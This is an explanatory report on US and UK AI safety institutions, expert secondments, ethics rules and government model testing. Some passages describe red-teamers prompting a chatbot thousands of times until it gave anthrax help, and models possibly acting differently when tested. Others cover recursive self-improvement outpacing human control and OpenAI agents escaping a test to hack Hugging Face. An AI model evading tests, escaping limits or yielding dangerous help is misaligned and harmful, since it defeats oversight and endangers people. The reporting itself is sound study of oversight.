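Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. On a 2023 podcast, he estimated a chance of up to about 50% that catastrophe would follow soon after AI reaches human level. His defenders thought this background suited the job. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Biden's order required work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". Kaushik also understood NIST scientists' unease about measuring hypothetical risks, and said it would be a shame for NIST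 to lose its best scientists over one appointment.

In April Raimondo made Christiano head of AI safety, a role overseeing tests of models for national security risks. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) lists four other appointees, including a Stanford political scientist and a former deputy chief operating officer of another Commerce agency. Christiano was still on staff in 2026, under a president with very different views on AI regulation.

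Cruz also mentioned Christiano in his letter to Raimondo, but he feared that Christiano's earlier job at OpenAI tied him too closely to the industry. The NIST critics feared instead that Christiano was too worried about AI. Cruz could hold both views, because he thought strict rules would protect established companies from new competitors. But a former employer is poor evidence of a person's loyalties. Zwetsloot said some people who had worked at large AI companies were quite critical of them because of what they had seen there.

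Horizon's fellows don't all think alike. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites a source close to Horizon who said that some were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls. Some have published essays against apocalyptic predictions about AI. In Congress, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans and six with Democrats. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology.

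Open selection can still produce a group with skewed views if the applicants are not typical. An effective altruism website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the heading "Global catastrophic risks". Readers of that site probably worry about such risks more than most AI engineers do. Horizon also recruits at universities. It has published no survey of its applicants' opinions, so the size of any skew is unknown.

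Governments would struggle to find experts with no strong opinions because, as Gailmard and Patty argued, the people who bother to learn a difficult policy field tend to be those who care about the policy. Almost everyone who has trained or tested a frontier model has worked for a developer or for a group that studies the risks. Departments could still recruit from both groups, so that ministers hear more than one view.

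### What they changed

Of all these people, Buchanan has the best-documented effect on policy. Semafor called him one of the key architects of Biden's restrictions on chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner connects this work to Anthropic because Moskovitz was a major investor in its first funding round in early 2021, and because Anthropic sent the Trump administration a letter in 2025 asking it to keep the controls. But the letter came more than two years after the first controls of October 2022, so it doesn't show why Buchanan supported them. He told the Examiner that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

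The newspaper concedes that such ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions, and that donors often support people who already agree with them. A foundation can change policy this way without giving instructions, by helping people with certain views become the obvious candidates for government jobs. To test that idea, a researcher would need to know whom the White House would have hired if Open Philanthropy had never funded the Georgetown centre. Export controls had many other supporters, so another adviser might well have helped write something similar.

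There is less evidence that Horizon fellows changed policy. Horizon's own profiles mention one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. These profiles show what the fellows worked on, but not what would have been different without them.

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The Senate put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final text, so any influence the fellow had on the bill didn't change the law.

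The evidence in an older energy policy case is more specific than any produced in the dispute over Horizon. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, describes an energy bill that passed the Senate in April 2016. Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked the staff who had worked on it by name, including Benjamin Reinke, a fellow. The American Nuclear Society, which had publicly endorsed the bill, had paid him $60,000. Nobody outside the committee knows which sections Reinke worked on, but the public record connects him and a sponsor with an interest to a particular bill.

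How much Westgarth influenced British policy depends on whether he helped draft the AI Opportunities Action Plan or only helped deliver it. Shone reports that he claimed on LinkedIn to have played a key role in drafting it, but the phrases openDemocracy quotes from his page are about "delivering" the plan and giving a "strategic steer" on its priorities. The government published the plan in January 2025, two months after he arrived, so he may have worked on the last drafts but spent most of his secondment helping to carry it out. The plan was mainly about computing power, data and wider use of AI, with few new duties for developers.

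The NIST staff who objected to Christiano did so before he had started work, based on what they predicted he would do. Their objections are evidence of distrust inside NIST, and a specialist whom colleagues distrust may find it harder to get a paper approved there. The objections can't establish that he biased a test or changed a rule.

### Disclosure, recusal and later jobs

Federal conflict-of-interest law covers people on assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. According to OPM, they may not take part in a matter in which they, their close family or their home organization has a financial interest. This rule would stop a company's employee from working on that company's contract. It would not obviously have stopped Buchanan from working on chip exports, because Georgetown had no clear financial stake in them and OPM's list doesn't mention a home organization's donors. He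 says he scrupulously followed all the rules, but he could have done so and still had the kind of connection that worries his critics.

Each assignment needs a written agreement, but since 1997 agencies have not had to send copies to OPM. GAO recommended in 2022 that OPM collect complete figures on borrowed staff. OPM refused, partly because of the extra work for agencies, and had not changed its position by May 2024. As a result, nobody knows how many people working on federal AI policy are on another employer's payroll, and Cruz had to ask each agency separately.

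OPM also says that agencies should not offer permanent jobs to people on these assignments, because the act isn't meant to help them change careers. Horizon advertises its fellowship as the start of a public service career, and over 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. The government needs people like these to stay, but for any fellow who enters an agency under the act, Horizon's aim conflicts with the act's purpose.

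Congress has separate rules. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) says that a fellow should not do work that directly or indirectly benefits the sponsor. In its example, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may help a committee but not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The rule is harder to apply when the sponsor is a philanthropy that wants safer AI and has no product to sell. The manual also states that the House technically can't enforce its rules against people who aren't its employees.

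The Senate requires more paperwork. An office must file a quarterly report on anyone paid by an outside body, and full-time fellows who stay more than 90 days must sign an agreement to follow the Senate's code of conduct, according to the Senate Ethics Committee (2021). Fellows must also disclose their personal finances if they earn above a threshold, which was $132,552 in 2021. Horizon's standard base salary for 2027 is just below even the 2021 threshold.

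Many fellows have ignored these requirements. POGO compared a list of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 with the filed forms and found that only 30% of the fellows had submitted both. Of 442 later reports, about 14% didn't name the source of the income. Even a correct form may not identify the original donor, because it has to name only the organization that pays the fellow. A Horizon fellow's form could therefore list Horizon but not Good Ventures. The House required no such reports when POGO investigated. POGO has its own fellows in Congress, and it publishes what it pays them and which office supervises them.

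Limits on later jobs are the weakest safeguard when officials write general rules. American law permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on certain matters they handled, mainly contracts, investigations and others that involve particular parties. An official who helped choose an industry-wide compute threshold can usually go to work for a company it affects. Dean Ball joined OpenAI the year after he drafted President Trump's AI Action Plan.

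Senior British officials need permission to take new jobs within two years of leaving, and often have to agree not to lobby the government for a time. A secondment can complicate these restrictions. Laura Gilbert ran the data science team in Downing Street and founded the government's AI incubator, which builds tools for public services. After leaving in January 2025, she returned to government for four months to help transfer her team to the technology department. Shone says the Tony Blair Institute had hired her and seconded her back, which could be a loophole in rules meant to stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues.

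Gilbert says the secondment came from the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organization founded by Oracle's Larry Ellison, who is also a major donor to the Tony Blair Institute. The biography in OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* supports her account, describing her as an Ellison Institute employee who spent one day a week at the Tony Blair Institute and another at the department. Her handover seems harmless, and it had little to do with regulating companies. But someone who works for a department and two outside bodies in the same week has no clear departure date from which a lobbying ban could start.

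Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the British government, joined Anthropic in 2026. In response, the campaigner Tom Darling called for a broader reset of the country's relations with technology companies. A long ban on such moves would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also deter many of the people Kratsios wants for tours of duty, because they could not return to the only industry that uses their skills.

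Better records would be less burdensome than longer bans. Existing disclosure rules mainly cover who pays a borrowed expert, and the public seldom learns which bills or rules that person worked on. It learned this about Reinke only because Murkowski chose to thank him in a speech. An agency or a senator's office could list the titles of those bills and rules in the agreement or form it already has to complete.

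## How the UK institute turns tests into influence

The AI Security Institute employs many of the specialists other British officials depend on, but it can't order a company to do anything. Its tests affect a rule only if a developer gives it access to a model and ministers or officials then act on the results.

### Money and people

Published figures for the AI Security Institute's size differ because they cover different things. The institute's own count of more than 100 technical staff excludes its policy, operations and strategy teams. The Indian Express, which carried a New York Times report from inside the institute, gave roughly 100 employees in total and £360m of government money. That sum is about five and a half times the institute's stated annual budget of £66m, so it probably covers several years' funding. The £240m that Mint's *AI oversight* says the institute got in 2025 probably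 does too.

Salaries are a fairly small part of the budget. If 100 technical staff all earned £145,000, the maximum below senior leadership, their pay would come to £14.5m, or 22% of the £66m budget. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers and more than £15m for research grants. The Prime Minister's Office has mentioned another £500m from the 2026 budget, but that sum also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

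### What the testers do with a model

Developers let the institute use many of their leading models before the public can. Its red team, whose members act as attackers, then tries to get round the safeguards. When the New York Times visited, four experts were asking a chatbot for help with making anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied.

The institute measures how well safeguards hold by recording how long its experts take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, this time rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. A delay of several hours may deter an amateur, but probably not a hostile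 state.

Other tests measure what a model can do. In one, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In December 2025 the institute found that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, task length grows about 2.8 times if it doubles every eight months and about 5.3 times if it doubles every five. A minister who used the older figure to plan the country's cyber defences would leave them badly out of date within a year or two.

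These results have weaknesses that a minister is unlikely to spot. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested than it does in ordinary use, and the institute is studying whether this happens. The testers also have limited information. The institute advertises "privileged access" to developers' approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers don't learn how companies train and create their top models. Both could be true, since a company can explain its safeguards without revealing its training methods. Without knowing those methods, testers can establish what a model did but will often struggle to explain why, or to predict whether its successor will do the same.

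### What developers do with the findings

The company that built the model is usually the first to hear about a problem. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times that developers try to fix what his team finds and then report back. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament from March, Narayan (2026) said that the tests had found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with before release.

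If this is right, the institute most often has influence through companies' decisions, which it can affect without a minister or a law. The evidence comes from people who want the institute to look useful, and Narayan did not list the repairs. But companies have good reasons to make the repairs, because the institute's skilled testers can find flaws that criminals might otherwise find after release.

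A company can also release a model despite the findings. On 16 June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models before launch, and that some of these could yield instructions for producing dangerous substances. The member said Anthropic had released "the model" regardless. The minister confirmed only that the institute had tested both models beforehand, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic may have fixed the worst problems and judged the rest tolerable, but the institute had no way to overrule that judgement.

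The institute doesn't always name the models in its published results. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models. Anonymity probably helps keep companies cooperating, but an MP who reads the results can't ask a particular company to explain itself.

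### Briefings behind closed doors

The institute keeps much of its research private and shares some findings only with certain government agencies and companies. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute works with the national security community. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, closer work with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI.

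The Home Office team shows how easily such links can be mistaken for influence. One of its first subjects was AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and the government was making it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing them. But ministers had announced that offence earlier in the same month that they announced the team. The team may have helped to define or enforce the offence, but it can't have prompted the decision to create it.

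The AI Now Institute objected to the closeness to defence for other reasons. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), it interpreted the partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities made this dangerous. The statement responded to an announcement, so it couldn't show that the UK institute's tests had become less critical. But a testing unit may come under pressure to find the technology safe enough if its main government customers want to use it.

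### Evidence without recommendations

In public, the institute has usually avoided telling ministers what the law should be. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, is meant to promote "a shared understanding" of what AI can do. According to the technology department's press release, the report was not intended to make policy recommendations. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* remarked on how careful the institute had been about this. Ten months before the report, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* described the institute's staff as scientists, "not politicians – nor should they be".

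This restraint has advantages. David Nutt lost his post as a drugs adviser after publicly criticising a minister's decision, whereas the institute has kept working under three prime ministers from two parties. Companies are also probably more willing to share models with testers who aren't campaigning for new duties on them.

The institute's evidence isn't neutral, because somebody has to choose what to measure. Ministers told the institute in 2025 not to work on bias, so a prime minister who relies on it will hear far more about hacking than about unfair lending decisions. The staff have opinions too. A Mint columnist wrote in September 2026 that many of them want more government intervention, although strict non-disclosure agreements stop them from discussing their work in public.

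The practice also makes the institute's influence hard to trace. Anyone could compare the AI Council's 16 recommendations with what the government did next, but a graph of doubling times contains no recommendations for the government to adopt. The institute could have changed policy a great deal without leaving a record, and frequent citations by officials wouldn't prove that it had.

### Six days in April

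The institute's test of Anthropic's Mythos model is the best example of how quickly it can work. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. It judged Mythos substantially more capable in cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

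On 15 April two ministers wrote to the country's business leaders, warning that new AI models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). techUK, a trade association for technology companies, connected the letter with the institute's analysis. The letter's timing and subject are consistent with that connection, but the ministers had other reasons to write. Anthropic had already called its own model dangerous, and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre published a separate warning in the Financial Times at about the same time. The institute probably mattered as a check on Anthropic's claim, because a company that says its product is too powerful to release could be advertising, and ministers would have looked foolish if they had repeated an exaggerated claim.

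The institute's test findings changed what ministers told businesses to worry about, but had no visible effect on regulation. Less than two weeks after the ministers' letter, Narayan answered an MP's written question about requiring independent safety assessments before developers build AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. He described the institute's role as building an evidence base for government decisions, and repeated that Britain would regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use". That approach puts duties on a bank or hospital that uses a model and leaves the model's developer largely alone.

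### Closer to the prime minister

When Burnham abolished the technology department on his first day as prime minister, in July 2026, the institute moved into the new office that serves the prime minister and the Cabinet. Ian Hogarth, who then chaired the institute, warned in Raconteur that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste time.

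The move brought the institute closer to Downing Street, with which it had always had ties. The institute began with a meeting there in 2023 between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and until September 2026 its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser. The move may matter more because it took the institute further from the business department, whose officials would write any AI bill. Narayan holds a joint post in both places, so much depends on how well the minister's staff pass papers between them.

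Parliament found the institute harder to reach that summer. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date the institute then proposed fell in a recess, when the committee's members were away. The reorganisation may explain some of the delay, but the MPs needed the institute's evidence to finish an inquiry into AI and work, and they had no way to get it sooner.

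### The letter of 29 November

De Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote Burnham a four-page letter. The government published it at Burnham's request on 30 November, the day he quoted it to the Liaison Committee. He followed it that evening with a two-page letter of his own, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

The directors wrote mainly about the use of AI to build better AI. The Straits Times quoted them as saying that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, their evidence came from three years of the institute's own research, from independent research organisations, and from data that OpenAI and Anthropic had shared.

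Anthropic reported that its Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It had not yet recorded any fully autonomous process for developing a new model. OpenAI reported that its average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

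Partial automation worried the directors too. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any error those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments may learn about new capabilities long after they exist. Signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, a summary of Politico's reporting.

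The directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also knew of no method that could fully ensure models act as their developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*.

The directors acknowledged how little they knew, both in the conclusion that Burnham read out and elsewhere. According to Inc. Russia, they could not say when progress would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power and new training data might slow it, and so might the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the evidence also relied on the developers' own assessments. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, adds that people still set research priorities and judge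 which ideas to pursue.

Some press reports attributed the institute's words to Burnham. The Associated Press did not mention the letter and quoted him as saying that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), on the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, presented the directors' main conclusion, that AI could outpace human control, as his own warning and left out their uncertainty. People who read only these reports would think the prime minister had made a technical judgement himself.

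Burnham kept the words "highly uncertain" when he quoted the letter to MPs, but the statement his office issued the next day said, without that caveat, that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Alex Stevens watched colleagues cut the caveats from his own figures over several drafts. In this case, the directors' full caveat is public, so readers can at least check Burnham's version against the original.

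### What the letter changed

Besides the Cabinet committee, Burnham announced a plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. The compact would be based on human control of AI systems, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for the public good. He said work had to start well before the summit, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

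In response to the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham also ordered an investigation, a review of the lessons and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. He would surely have done all this without a letter about AI research. He told MPs that the government was treating the attack as AI-enabled because of its speed and nature, but investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

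Burnham's calls to company heads on the Saturday before the letter are a stronger rival explanation for it. Earlier in November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay proposing principles for AI legislation, including risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators. Burnham's demand for independent checks could have come from that essay as easily as from the institute. His four principles left out Amodei's idea of managing the pace of development, so he wasn't simply repeating what Anthropic wanted.

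The letter and the calls weren't independent of each other either. The directors relied on figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Burnham asked Amodei what Anthropic was seeing in its own research. If he heard about the same trend on Saturday and read about it on Sunday, the letter may have seemed to confirm the calls, though it rested partly on the same evidence. The institute's own three years of testing added evidence that the companies couldn't, especially on how often safeguards fail.

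Other people had been pressing Burnham since the summer. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Burnham faced questions about AI in the Commons that week, and that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to him calling for a multinational treaty. The warning about self-improvement and the call for an international agreement had therefore both entered public debate more than two months before the directors wrote.

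The letter and the announcements match most clearly on the institute's next task. The directors said they would soon publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, the transparency of automated research and risk management. Burnham's promise of international standards before the Miami meeting made that work part of his diplomacy. But Downing Street might have asked for the standards first, and only the messages exchanged before 29 November could show whether it did.

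Judging by the public evidence, the letter supplied Burnham's central argument and gave the institute a larger role in his plan. It probably didn't put AI on his agenda or give him the idea of an agreement. Its main contribution may have been to make his case more respectable. Until then, the best-known warnings had come from people who ran AI companies or had just resigned from one, and a prime minister seeking a treaty with other governments is better off quoting his own scientists.

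The letter also moved the institute somewhat away from its earlier restraint. The *Trends Report* had disclaimed policy recommendations, but a year later the directors promised to write standards for the industry. Voluntary standards aren't law, but they set out how developers ought to behave.

### Access on American terms

Narayan told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). That position weakened on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although comparable American bodies had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

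Three more models followed on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet only weeks earlier, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. American authorities may have finished testing that model first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

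British officials told the Financial Times that the loss of Mythos 5.1 pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. De Zoete played it down, writing to Liam Byrne, the MP who had complained about the delayed meeting, that no organisation outside the United States had received the model and that the institute spoke daily with Anthropic and other companies. Both accounts could be right. Anthropic may have had nothing against the institute, but a rule that excludes all foreign organisations still shuts it out.

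The institute therefore needs the goodwill of both a foreign government and the companies, and even with the access announced in October, it has no right to see the next model. When its staff can't test a model themselves, the evidence they offer a minister has to rely more on the developer's figures, whose limits the directors acknowledged in November.

Burnham's international plans have the same weakness. He has offered other countries the institute's help in making frontier models safe, but American companies control most of the models it would need. He will also have to persuade President Trump to support the Manchester Compact. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the United States already has one.

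### A promise without a bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* complained that the government had yet to introduce a bill and blamed competing priorities. A year later, Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

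Critics see this as the main limit on the institute's influence. The peer who raised the Mythos and Fable tests in June called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient" for such capable models and wanted the institute to have legal powers. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then asked Narayan whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain shouldn't need developers' permission to see what data goes into their models.

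OpenAI and Anthropic have both complained that the British institute and its American counterpart test models in different ways, according to Raconteur. The same model could pass one country's tests and fail the other's. This matters little while the findings are not binding, but it would become a serious objection if a minister wanted to use them to block a release.

The institute's defenders point to what it has achieved without powers. In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told LBC that Britain had the best-funded and best-resourced security institute in the world, and cited the test of GPT-6 Astra. The institute told ITPro that AI risks cross borders, that no country can tackle them alone, and that it would keep working closely with the United States while building its own scientific understanding. Companies might also become more guarded with testers who could punish them. This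 is a reasonable defence of how the institute finds and repairs faults, but a weaker answer to the September refusals, which happened even though the institute had no power to punish anyone.

Ministers have mostly cited the institute as one of the things they are doing instead of legislating. Asked in May 2026 how the government was making sure that companies develop AI responsibly, Narayan named the institute first, then a growing industry of private AI auditors and regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. None of these puts a new duty on frontier developers. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that the manifesto promise relied on hypothetical dangers in 2024 and that Mythos has since made them real. The institute did much to establish that Mythos was as capable as Anthropic claimed. Its evidence has therefore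 strengthened the case for the law, although having the institute also makes it easier for ministers to postpone it.

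## How the US centre lost control of its findings

Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, also tested Mythos, and the scores appear in the appendix to a July report on a Chinese model. Between April and July, the Trump administration forced out one of the centre's directors, reportedly told staff to stop publishing model assessments, and restricted two newer Anthropic models with little visible regard for the centre's tests.

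None of this required a change in the law. No statute sets out the centre's duties, so the president and the commerce secretary can change almost everything about it except its regular budget. Congress is considering bills that would set out those duties.

### Name and mission

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (May 2025) reported that the US AI Safety Institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. The institute had also missed that year's AI summit in Paris. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

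The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is awkward for a testing unit, because a finding that an American model is dangerous also gives foreign governments a reason to regulate it.

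The testing continued, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. ARI, an advocacy group, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. But Lutnick's statement limited the centre to leading "unclassified" evaluations. This limit mattered a year later, when the White House decided to classify much of the testing of models' hacking capabilities.

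The 2026 renaming is less informative about the centre. In late September President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The order defined the new term the same way as the old one for the time being. CAISI became CAISSI, and NIST kept the centre's list of duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

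### Directors who did not stay

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026 and held the job for four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says the White House asked him to resign after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. The Commerce Department presumably knew where he had worked. If so, it did not have the final say over who ran its own centre.

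Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first administration, took over about a week after the news of Burns's removal. He resigned in July, after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has also been acting director since then.

The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure but gave no reason, according to Financial Express. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that the White House had reportedly "ousted both" men, although earlier in the letter he said Fall had resigned. Khanna relied on press reports, so his letter is not independent evidence that anyone pushed Fall out. The explanations for Burns's removal come from unnamed officials.

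Short tenures probably weakened the centre, whatever the reasons for them. Fall had been in the job for about six weeks when Commerce restricted the Anthropic models in June. The Treasury officials whom Heclo and Wildavsky studied had spent years learning whose figures to trust, and Fall had no time to earn that kind of trust at the White House.

### What the centre may publish

In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation, and NIST's news list from June doesn't include it. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times, reports that White House officials ordered the announcement removed while they finished an executive order on AI.

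Trump signed the order on 2 June. It asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The order assigned the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills, according to a Republican senator's letter published in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). One of those agency heads, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

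About a week after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to the Journal. CAISI staff could still test models and brief other agencies.

The Journal's sources for this instruction were unnamed, and some had a motive to talk. Officials who thought CAISI was already doing the work in the new order were upset at Cairncross's growing role. In the comments the Journal quoted, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she didn't address the halt. Budd's letter of 30 June refers only to "reports" that someone had told CAISI to stop. The evidence for the executive order is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the publication ban, although the centre's later silence about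 American models fits the Journal's account.

The halt was only partial. On 17 July CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It also published a joint study with the British institute of another Chinese model, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to evaluate whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, to publish the results. Khanna cited reports that the centre no longer published such findings. The GLM-5.2 assessment is consistent with his complaint, since it covers general ability, hacking, safeguards and resistance to hijacking but has no section on censorship. The staff may have run out of time, or someone may have told them to leave it out. Omitting it broke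 no rule, because the Action Plan was the "should" document that Dean Ball described.

The centre had been publishing little about American models for some time. In 2024 it published tests of unreleased American models with the British institute, but the recent evaluations in NIST's June list were of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The halt therefore ended less reporting on American models than the news coverage implied. But it came just before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July, when an independent government account of American models would have been most useful.

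The centre can still publish methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI model gives a person with a task (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Results can also reach the public through a partner. In October Scale AI released a test of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a dangerous use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

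Secrecy has a reasonable defence, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help criminals. Budd himself welcomed the NSA's involvement. A president can act on a classified finding as easily as on a public one, but he can ignore it more easily, because members of Congress, companies and reporters won't know about it.

### The order against Mythos and Fable

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. The dates come from a letter by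 five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

CAISI seems to have tested "the model" days before it went offline, but its results are not public. Transformer, citing Politico, lists the officials who took part in the first White House discussions:

- Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director
- Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary
- Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary
- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control side of Commerce
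- Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary
- Richard Walters, a deputy chief of staff
- Walker Barrett, a presidential policy assistant

None of them worked for CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, probably 15 June, three days after the order.

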